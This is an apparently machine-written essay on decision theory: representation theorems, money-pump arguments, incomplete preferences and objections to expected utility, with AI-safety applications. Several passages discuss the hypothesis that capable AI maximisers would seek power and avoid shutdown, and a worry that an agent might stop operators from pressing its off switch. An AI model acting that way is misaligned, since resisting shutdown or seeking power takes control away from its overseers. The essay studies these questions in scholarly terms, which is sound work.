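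Such bets are informative only if the agent's preferences meet some further conditions. Its ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state, and which of two events it would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Savage's counterpart of independence, the sure-thing principle, requires the agent to ignore any state in which the two acts it is comparing have the same outcome. Another axiom ensures that there are events of arbitrarily small probability, such as long runs of heads. If the preferences satisfy all the axioms, they determine a unique probability function, which represents the agent's beliefs, and a utility function that is unique up to scale and shift.

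This is a strong result, but it requires an implausibly rich set of acts. The agent must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that leads to a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. Describing the outcomes in more detail makes the problem worse. If lemonade is better in hot weather, the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", and the agent must consider an act that produces this outcome when the weather is cold.

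The sure-thing principle is also reasonable only when the agent's acts do not affect the probabilities of the states. Suppose a defender is deciding whether to install a security update, and the states are "an intruder gets in tonight" and "nobody gets in". Installing the update changes how likely these are. The modeller must then look for states that the agent considers independent of its acts, which requires knowing some of its beliefs before deriving them.

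### Bolker and Jeffrey: acts as propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided both problems in 1965 by dropping the distinction between acts, states and outcomes. All three become propositions, such as "the update is on the machine" or "there is a breach", and the agent has both a degree of belief in each proposition and a desirability for it. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the mutually exclusive ways in which *p* could be true, then

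Des(*p*) = Σᵢ Des(*p*ᵢ) × P(*p*ᵢ | *p*)

Because the probabilities are conditional on *p*, acts can affect them. (Causal decision theorists reject this formula, since an act can be evidence for something that it does nothing to cause.)

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the matching representation theorem. Preferences must again be complete, transitive and continuous, but an axiom called averaging replaces independence. It says that if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" must not be better than both or worse than both. Bolker also needs an axiom called impartiality, which in effect makes the agent's preferences consistent about which propositions are equally probable. Impartiality is less intuitive, and Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

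Agents need preferences only over propositions that they consider possible, so the strange acts disappear. In exchange, the theorem no longer determines the agent's beliefs. The following invented numbers describe two agents awaiting a report on last night, with the desirability of learning nothing new set at 0:

| Report | Agent 1: probability | Agent 1: desirability | Agent 2: probability | Agent 2: desirability |
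|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 0.30 | 6 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Outage | 0.30 | −2 | 0.25 | −3 |
| Breach | 0.40 | −3 | 0.30 | −5 |

Agent 1 thinks a breach is more likely than no loss, and Agent 2 thinks the opposite, but they rank the three reports and all combinations of them in the same order. For example, "no loss or a breach" is mildly good news for both, with a desirability of about 0.86 for Agent 1 and 1 for Agent 2. An observer who knew only these preferences could not tell which event an agent thought was more likely. The philosopher James Joyce restored a unique probability function by adding separate axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely, so beliefs no longer have to be inferred from preferences alone.

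### Description, rule or mechanism

*Rational decisions*, a set of slides for Russell and Norvig's chapter on utility, concludes from the axioms only that a rational agent's behaviour is "describable as maximization of expected utility". People also read representation theorems as making stronger claims, either giving a rule for choosing or showing what is inside the agent.

The theorem describes only agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and it takes experiments to find out whether a particular agent's do. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that people's preferences do not. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

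Describing a program as an expected-utility maximiser also rules out almost no behaviour unless the outcomes are fixed in advance. Suppose a program waits on Monday and isolates the host on Tuesday, with the same evidence and costs. Its preferences seem inconsistent, but some utility function fits both choices if "an outage on Monday" and "an outage on Tuesday" count as different outcomes.

People can use the theorem to extend simple preferences to complicated cases. The owner of a network may not know how to compare two plans with dozens of possible outcomes, but may be able to say what chance of a breach would be as bad as an outage that is sure to happen. If the owner accepts the axioms, answers to a few such questions determine the owner's other preferences. This seems to me the theorem's main practical value, though it depends on the axioms being good ones.

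The theorem cannot justify its own axioms. They need a separate argument, such as the argument that agents who violate them will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. If an agent ought to satisfy the axioms, it follows that it ought to act *as if* it maximised expected utility, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that this conclusion adds nothing to the axioms. They imagine Jones, who attaches the highest expected utility to drinking a glass of fine whisky but prefers to pour it down the sink. Jones's preferences could still be those of some puritanical expected-utility maximiser, so the axioms give no grounds for criticising them.

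The claim about what is inside the agent goes furthest beyond the mathematics. A cash machine, in Meacham and Weisberg's comparison, can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. Even Savage's unique probability function is unique only on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a general recipe for changing an agent's beliefs and compensating with utilities that depend on the state. Applied to the host-isolation example, it gives these two agents:

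- One believes that the host is compromised with probability 0.15. It assigns a loss of 100 to a breach and 20 to isolating the host, whether or not there is an intruder.
- The other believes that the host is compromised with probability 0.5. It assigns a loss of 30 to a breach, 6 to isolating a compromised host and 34 to isolating a clean one.

One agent thinks an intruder is unlikely and the other thinks the chance is even, but both calculate an expected loss of 15 for waiting and 20 for isolating. They would also agree about every other act, provided that the second agent's losses are adjusted in the same way.

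Whether this matters depends on what probabilities and utilities are supposed to be. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that typically philosophers regard them as psychologically real, while economists regard them only as representations of preferences. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, agrees with the economists about preferences, even for those who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms. In software, the same utility function can represent both a program that calculates expected losses and one that follows a fixed threshold, but only the first program contains that function.

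### Starting from preferences or from a measure

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive a utility function from an agent's preferences, whereas Russell and Norvig's definition uses a performance measure to determine which actions are rational. The same agent can therefore be rational by one standard and irrational by the other. For example, a program that prefers a breach to an outage, and an outage to no loss, can satisfy all four axioms, but it is irrational by Russell and Norvig's definition if its owner's performance measure rewards security.

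The theorem also doesn't establish that an agent should maximise the expected value of any given measure. It guarantees that *some* function's expected values rank the options as the owner does, but the owner's chosen score may not be that function. Suppose isolating a host causes an outage costing £20,000, a breach costs £100,000, and the designer uses money lost as the measure. A program that minimises expected cost will isolate the host when the probability of compromise exceeds 0.20. But the owner, who might not survive a loss of £100,000, is indifferent between a certain outage and a 10% chance of a breach. On a scale where a breach has utility 0 and no loss has utility 1, the outage has utility 0.9, so the owner would want the host isolated at any probability above 0.10. At 0.15, the program correctly maximises its expected performance measure by waiting, but the owner would prefer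 to isolate the host.

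## The argument that other agents can be exploited

The best-known argument for the axioms is that agents who violate them will, in some situations, give up money or something else they value for nothing. Philosophers use it to argue that rationality requires the axioms. Writers on AI safety use it to predict what capable machines will be like, and in that form it runs as follows:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are courses of action worse than another available one by the agent's own preferences.
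2. Sufficiently capable artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable artificial agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in papers in 2007 and 2008, and the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time on taxi rides. He presents the example as one of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point towards expected utility.

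*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why the conclusion mattered so much. Theoretical work suggests that maximisers of many different utility functions would seek power and avoid being shut down. If advanced AI systems will inevitably be maximisers, any method of making them safe has to deal with those tendencies.

### Pumping money out of a cycle

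The most extensive defence of the axioms along these lines is by Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*. It opens in 1955 with a job candidate and three contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The candidate prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. B pays only slightly less than C and is more prestigious, so the candidate prefers B to C. The candidate prefers A to B for the same reason. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to change to C, $20 to change to B and $20 to change back to A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less.

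A candidate who knew the offers in advance could avoid this. Suppose only the last trade costs anything, and let A− be contract A with slightly less money. The candidate would accept the last trade, from B to A−, so accepting the second trade means ending up with A−, while refusing it means keeping C. Since the candidate prefers C to A−, they refuse the second trade and pay the dean nothing.

Gustafsson's answer is to ask for the payment first. The candidate holds A, and the dean makes three offers, each one only if the candidate has refused those before it:

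1. Pay a little to keep A and end the negotiation (A−).
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

At the third offer the candidate would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B, so the first offer is a choice between A− and B. If the candidate prefers A to B by any margin, a small enough payment leaves A− better than B, so the candidate pays. The candidate could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson can raise the price above $1,000,000, provided that small differences in money don't change the candidate's preferences.

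This argument assumes that only the options still available should affect a choice, a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. It also assumes that the agent doesn't care about the history of the trades. An agent that preferred B to A− when it could have kept A would refuse to pay. Gustafsson considers that preference irrational, because a lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

Gustafsson argues that rationality should not depend on luck, so preferences that would lead to a pointless loss in even one possible situation are irrational in all situations. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean, or even that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. A prediction about AI needs more than this argument, because an AI system with cyclic preferences loses nothing if no one ever makes the offers.

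### What the theorems establish

Cycles are only one way to violate the axioms, whereas the argument about AI needs every agent that is not an expected-utility maximiser to be vulnerable. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that none of the theorems usually cited for this claim establishes it:

- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to utility functions. Dominated strategies do not come into them.
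- Dutch book theorems show that an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. They constrain beliefs and leave preferences open.
- Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from conditions on degrees of belief, and also leaves preferences open.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. It shows that a policy for responding to observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that rules out no possible circumstance. But it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

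Omohundro's own derivation has a similar hole, because it treats any preferences without cycles as a complete ranking.

In the comments on Thornley's objection, one critic replied that such theorems do exist and proved a small one. Suppose the agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, which is negative if it would demand payment, and that no round trip ever costs it money overall. Then an agent that would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, must demand payment to return to world 1, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money.

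Economists have a related result about shopping. Suppose a shopper's records show two apples bought at £2 each and one bought at £1. Swapping the quantities would have bought the same three apples for £4 instead of £5, so the records contain a money pump. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) cites a theorem that a shopper's records are free of money pumps if and only if there is some well-behaved utility function for which every purchase maximises the value of the goods minus their cost. This links exploitation to utility, but only for purchases at known prices, not for choices under uncertainty.

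Thornley answered that the critic's theorem excludes only cycles. The critic had already acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every possible move. By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. The critic thought an informal summary cannot list every assumption, and that the more important assumption to highlight was that the AI has goals at all.

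That defence is fair for informal summaries in general but weaker here, because the argument is meant to show that capable AI systems will be expected-utility maximisers. Expected-utility maximisers must have complete preferences, and a theorem that assumes completeness cannot show that AI systems will have them.

### Trading across a gap

An agent violates completeness if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap, and it can be distinguished from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar, but someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg.

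A hypothetical program manages a hospital's network. It evaluates plans by their hours of service and by how well they keep patient records private, but it has no set rate for trading one against the other. It prefers one plan to another only if the first is better in one respect and no worse in the other.

| Plan | Hours of service per day | Records kept private |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 500 |
| A− | 19 | 500 |
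| B | 12 | 800 |

The program prefers A to A− but can't compare B with either. Suppose it starts with A and someone offers B in exchange. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it might accept. If someone then offers A− for B, it might accept that too, and it would have lost an hour of service for nothing.

However, the program's preferences don't force it to make either trade. Thornley proposes a simple rule that prevents the loss: the program never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

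If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices, the rule can never require it to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the rule excludes Y and leaves Z. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down X.

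Gustafsson accepts that the two-step pump does not force a loss, and adds that it is a poor scheme for the exploiter, who may simply end up having swapped B for A. The book therefore constructs another pump that is meant to compel the agent. To apply it to the hospital program, add two plans: A−−, with 18 hours and 500 records, and B−, with 11 hours and 800 records. The program holds A and receives up to four offers to exchange it, which end as soon as it accepts one:

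1. Exchange A for A−.
2. Exchange A for A−−.
3. Exchange A for B.
4. Exchange A for B−.

At the fourth offer the program might accept or refuse, since it cannot compare A with B−. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, but not to anything the program prefers to B, so a cautious program takes B. The second offer is then a choice between A−− and B, and again the program might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, but not to anything the program prefers to A−. The cautious program accepts A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

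Thornley's rule also defeats this pump. A program that has turned down B will not accept B−, and one that has turned down A− will not accept A−−, so it can safely refuse all four offers. Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, which is to follow an adopted plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He concedes that the pump would fail if rationality required this, but argues that it does not, because at the fourth offer the program has no preference for sticking to its plan and the lost chance of B is a sunk cost.

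This reply may succeed as an argument about rationality, but it is weak as a prediction about AI, because a designer can build a program that remembers what it has turned down whether or not rationality requires it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and suggest that the success of such rules is a reason to doubt Decision-Tree Separability, and therefore the claim that rational preferences must be complete.

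The dispute affects the other axioms because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Without that assumption, money pumps still count against cyclic preferences, but against little else. Gustafsson admits that, even with completeness, the argument for continuity is only "almost" a money pump. Someone who would never accept a risk of sudden death for a second candy bar will pay the same fixed sum to remove a risk of death whether it is one in a thousand or one in a billion. This may be foolish, but the person does get a lower risk of death for the money.

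Giving up completeness creates its own problem. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, independence conflicts with another plausible principle, that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

### Whether the gaps last

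In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formalises the idea behind Thornley's rule as Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences and picks any that was not worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never pursues a dominated strategy, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result also covers agents that are uncertain what will happen, if they take their own later choices into account.

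An agent might avoid losses in this way and still end up acting as if its preferences were complete, because each choice it makes restricts the later ones. Petersen argues that this will not happen if the agent knows which choices lie ahead. For unforeseen choices, the effect has a proven limit. If the options can be sorted into groups so that the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, its choice will always stay open between at least as many options as there are groups. Some incomplete preferences do not allow such a sorting. The hospital program, for example, can compare a plan with 12 hours and 500 records to both A and B but cannot compare A to B, so this guarantee does not cover it.

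The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in the comments that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. This matters because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to solve the shutdown problem of designing a useful agent that neither prevents people from pressing its off switch nor tries to get them to press it. Wentworth worried that the agent would commit itself to a plan in which nobody presses the switch, and would then stop its operators from changing this.

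Petersen replied that picking a plan does not reveal a preference for it. An agent offered A, an improved A and B might take B today and the improved A tomorrow. Thornley's design has further requirements meant to stop the agent from manipulating the switch.

Both are partly right. The agent's behaviour may well fit some complete ranking over a single run, but it need not over many runs. If the hospital program sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A, a complete ranking can explain this only as a tie. If A and B were tied, the program would always choose a slightly improved A over B, but a program with a preferential gap doesn't always do so. For the shutdown problem, the important question is whether the agent would ever use resources to change whether someone presses the switch. Wentworth and Petersen came to focus on this question but did not settle it.

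### The cost of becoming unexploitable

Proponents expect capable agents to avoid dominated strategies because being exploitable looks like a form of incompetence. Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, customers will abandon the less competent ones, and AI will increasingly help to improve AI, so these pressures should remove exploitability. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose argument Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse, replies that the drawbacks of avoiding exploitation completely would probably outweigh the benefits.

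Satisfying the axioms brings limited gains because exploitation requires an exploiter who knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the right things to trade. Such an exploiter can usually find another method. Fraudsters can still deceive an agent that satisfies the axioms, better-informed investors can still profit at its expense, and states can still threaten it.

Making an AI system's preferences consistent has several drawbacks. The work could have gone into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets. Consistency across every possible choice also takes a great deal of computation. And an AI system that is designing its successor may not want to remove its own inconsistencies. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it could build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, but the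 original system prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome.

Some successful organisations are exploitable in principle. Bales gives the example of a company board that votes by majority on three options, X, Y and Z. The members might rank them like this:

- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, so its preferences form a cycle like the job candidate's. Companies face strong competitive pressure, yet many still decide by majority vote, presumably because nobody is in a position to take their money by exploiting such cycles or because voting has other advantages.

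Yudkowsky anticipates part of this, accepting that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a machine is much more intelligent than people, they may be unable to spot its remaining mistakes, so they could reasonably treat it as coherent. This supports a weaker premise, that capable AI will avoid the losses that people could notice or cause. Bales reaches a similar conclusion, suggesting that development will push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This claim is more plausible than the original, but we can infer little from it about how such systems would behave in unfamiliar situations.

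### Competition and training

In 2026 Levine gave two reasons to expect AI agents to act like maximisers even if nobody designs them that way. First, competition may select for maximisers, since an agent that pays to make a series of trades that brings it back to where it started ends up poorer. Second, reinforcement learning, the dominant method of training agents, encodes an objective explicitly in the reward.

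Competition can select only against losses that actually occur, so it should weed out cycles that other traders find and exploit. The hospital program loses nothing to these trades if it follows Thornley's rule, so competition would not select against it because of them. Departures from expected utility are also not always a disadvantage in markets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which competitive markets protect agents whose preferences depart from expected utility, and other work in which these preferences are evolutionarily stable.

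Training seems to provide a better argument for completeness than money pumps do. The reward function scores even options that people find hard to compare. If it scores B above A, a program that picks between them arbitrarily will get less reward than one that always picks B, and training will tend to correct the arbitrary choice even if no one exploits it. One defender of the original argument has suggested that complete preferences may also be the easier design, because an agent that has them needs no special rule to avoid dominated strategies.

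But this pressure applies only to the kinds of choice that come up in training, and trained agents often do not adopt the reward as their own utility function. Developers could also deliberately keep some of an agent's preferences incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose AI assistants with complete preferences within each task and none between tasks, so that an assistant would have no reason to steer its user towards requests that are easier to satisfy. They say it remains unclear how to build such assistants at scale.

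## Objections to the axioms

Money-pump arguments try to show that an agent who violates the axioms can be led to lose money. Some critics of expected utility start instead with preferences that look reasonable but violate an axiom. The best-known cases concern independence, precise probabilities, completeness and continuity, and each has led theorists to propose a rival rule for rational choice.

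### Independence: the Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that still troubles the theory. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the options pay these amounts in millions of dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain. Most also prefer C to D because they will probably win nothing either way, and C offers a much larger prize at nearly the same odds.

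No utility function fits both preferences. Let the utility of $0 be 0, and write *x* for the utility of $1 million and *y* for the utility of $5 million. Preferring A to B requires

*x* > 0.89*x* + 0.10*y*, that is, 0.11*x* > 0.10*y*

whereas preferring C to D requires 0.10*y* > 0.11*x*. The table shows where the conflict comes from. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to D and B is identical to C. Independence tells the agent to ignore what two options share, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer D to C.

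The common choices may be mistakes, but recent evidence makes it hard to dismiss all violations of the axioms that way. Allais put problems of this kind to Leonard Savage in Paris in 1952, and Savage's answers violated his own sure-thing principle. He later changed them and concluded that he had corrected an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then gave them lotteries and let them reconsider any conflicts. Many revised their choices to fit the axioms. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) finds evidence of bias in that method. Its own experiment could clearly classify about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% violated axioms only by mistake, and 52% violated at least one intentionally. The experiment covered several axioms, so the 52% does not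 measure how many people reject independence.

Some defenders of expected utility accept the common choices and redescribe the outcomes. Someone who wins nothing with B has given up a guaranteed $1 million, so they call that outcome "$0 and regret". If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, B has an expected utility of 1.09 without the regret, compared with 1 for A. A is better only if the regretful outcome has a utility below −9. Some people may feel that much regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two worries about this strategy. If theorists can always add such details, the theory rules out almost nothing, as with the outages on Monday and Tuesday. And because the axioms require preferences over all combinations of outcomes and probabilities, the agent must rank impossible options, such as regretting the loss of a guaranteed $1 million that nobody offered.

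### Buchak's rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people can have two different reasons to avoid risk. One coffee drinker prefers one cup for certain to an even chance of two or none because she can't tolerate a second cup. Another has the same preference but would enjoy the second cup as much as the first; he cares a lot about being sure of getting at least one. Expected-utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second cup less than the first.

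Expected-utility maximisation can have absurd consequences. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser that would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

Buchak adds a risk function *r*, which represents how much the agent cares about benefits that come only if things go well. List a gamble's utilities from worst to best as *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of doing at least as well as *u*ᵢ. The risk-weighted expected utility is

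REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r* of the chance of getting it. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², unlikely improvements count for less, and the Allais options come out as follows:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02
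- D: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

The agent prefers A to B and C to D, as most people do. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that improving any possible outcome still always improves the gamble under this rule, because *r* is strictly increasing. Easwaran's own version keeps this property while allowing infinite weight on the worst outcome, so that the agent puts the worst case first.

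An agent that gives up independence will sometimes refuse free information. Suppose the agent is about to choose between A and B, and someone offers to reveal, for free, whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, A and B pay the same. If it is, the agent will choose B, because a 10/11 chance of $5 million is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for A. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing B, worth 0.9901, whereas without it the agent can take A, worth 1. The agent will refuse the offer and would even pay a little to avoid hearing the answer, while an expected-utility maximiser would do neither. Since Russell and Norvig treat looking before crossing the road as a basic part of rationality, this is a serious drawback in a rival account.

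Paying to stay ignorant also looks like a dominated strategy, because the agent could keep its money and take A regardless of what it hears. According to the review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she answers that this option is not really available to an agent that foresees it will switch to B. The agent can instead settle on a plan at the start and stick to it, which protects it from exploitation much as Thornley's rule protects an agent with incomplete preferences.

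Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, doubt that Buchak's rule explains the common choices. Expected utility gives the same answer whether "$1 million" is a single outcome or stands for all the lives that might follow from it. Buchak's rule can give different answers, so its user has to describe outcomes completely, and even a person guaranteed a million faces an uncertain life. Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the scale where $1 million is worth 1. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², B scored 0.900 and A 0.887, while C still beat D. They tried a range of other exponents and found none that restored the common pattern with that standard deviation. Even the original *p*² is rather extreme, since an agent that values every dollar equally would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

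A supporter of Buchak could say that agents may decide for themselves how far ahead to describe outcomes. But the rule's recommendations would then depend on where the agent stopped, and a designer who used the rule would have to justify that stopping point as well as the risk function.

### Precise probabilities: the Ellsberg urn

Allais's lotteries have known probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn in which some are unknown. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

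| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they consider red more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they consider black more likely, since yellow contributes equally to both bets. No probabilities fit both preferences, and together the preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

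The preferences seem less strange in ordinary cases. Someone might know that two tennis players are evenly matched, and know nothing about two others. The evidence favours neither player in either match, so if each player's chance of winning had to be a single probability, it would be one half in both matches. Yet it seems reasonable to bet only on the match one knows about.

Theorists who want to allow this replace the agent's single probability function with a set of them. A common rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. For the four Ellsberg bets, in the order of the table, the lowest values are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3 of the prize, so the rule gives the usual preferences.

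In the host-isolation example, suppose the program can establish only that the probability of compromise lies between 0.05 and 0.30. The losses are again 20 for isolating the host and 100 for a breach. The highest expected loss from waiting is 30, so the cautious rule isolates the host, although a program with a single estimate of 0.15 would wait. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case. With a best estimate of 0.15, the program waits only if that estimate gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

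Defenders of precise probabilities reply that merely disliking unknown odds is not a good practical reason for a choice. The cautious rule also gives odd values to bets considered separately. Under it, the bet on black is worth $0 and the bet on "red or yellow" about $33, but anyone who holds both is certain to win $100. An agent using this rule has to consider everything it has at stake before it can value any one bet, which is a heavy demand on a program that makes thousands of small decisions.

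Sets of probabilities also appear in the theory of ideal AI agents. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of such an agent, in 2000. AIXI considers every environment a program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises expected reward. Some of these programs stop making predictions, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so AIXI's probabilities for what happens next can add up to less than 1.

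The standard approach treats the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat it as ignorance instead, and let the agent pursue a wide class of utility functions in place of reward. They calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which for utilities of zero or more is

∫ ν(*u* ≥ *b*) d*b*, taken over all *b* from 0 upwards

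Here ν(*u* ≥ *b*) is the probability of reaching a utility of at least *b*. Missing probability counts towards it only if every possible continuation reaches a utility of at least *b*. The result is the lowest expected utility among all the ways of assigning the missing probability.

The choice between the death and ignorance readings makes no difference to a reward-maximising agent if the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation is then zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. Otherwise, it can change which action the agent takes. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns 2, but each use of action 2 has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 1/2^*t*. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end counts as death, always taking action 2 is worth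 2/3. On the ignorance reading, it is worth 4/3, because the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation still pays 1 per step. The rule that assumes the worst therefore chooses action 2, which the standard rule avoids. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the gap as ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst.

### Completeness: several utility functions at once

The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought it was inaccurate as a description of real life, like some of the other axioms, but unlike them was hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. He was not the first to doubt it. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, count von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves among those who recognised that people cannot always compare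 their options.

Aumann showed that dropping completeness does not require dropping utilities. In the theory that grew out of this work, a set of utility functions represents the agent, which prefers one option to another if every function in the set ranks it higher. The hospital program from the money-pump argument is a simple case. Plan A offers 20 hours of service and 500 private records, A− offers 19 and 500, and B offers 12 and 800. If a private record is worth 0.01 hours, the plans score 25, 24 and 20. If it is worth 0.05 hours, they score 45, 44 and 52. A scores higher than A− at both exchange rates, but B scores lowest at the first and highest at the second. The program's full set contains a utility function for every positive exchange rate, so the program prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them.

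In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) suggest interpreting a set of utilities as a lack of confidence in one's tastes, perhaps because one has not had time to think them through. A defender of completeness can go further and argue that the program has a correct exchange rate but is uncertain about it, so it should assign a probability to each possible rate and maximise expected utility as usual. That would restore a complete ranking, though it assumes that a correct rate exists.

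A set of utility functions does not determine what to choose when the functions disagree. Suppose one function ranks three options X, Y, Z from best to worst, and another ranks them Z, Y, X. Aumann's rule permits any option that no single alternative beats on every function, so it permits Y. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule requires an option to be best according to at least one function, which excludes Y. The money pump against incomplete preferences, if it works, relies on the agent being free to choose either of two options when its utility functions disagree about which is better.

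Gambles cause a deeper problem. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. The consumer has no preference between the status quo and gaining four apples while losing two oranges, or between the status quo and gaining four oranges while losing two apples. If a coin toss decides which trade takes place, the consumer gains an apple and an orange on average, which seems a reason to accept. But under the principle of Negative Dominance, an agent should prefer a gamble to the status quo only if it prefers at least one of the possible outcomes to the status quo. The consumer prefers neither, so under this principle it should not prefer the toss.

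Independence gives the opposite answer, provided that the consumer values gambles on a single fruit at their average:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges. By independence, an equal chance of all four results is also as good as (0, 0).
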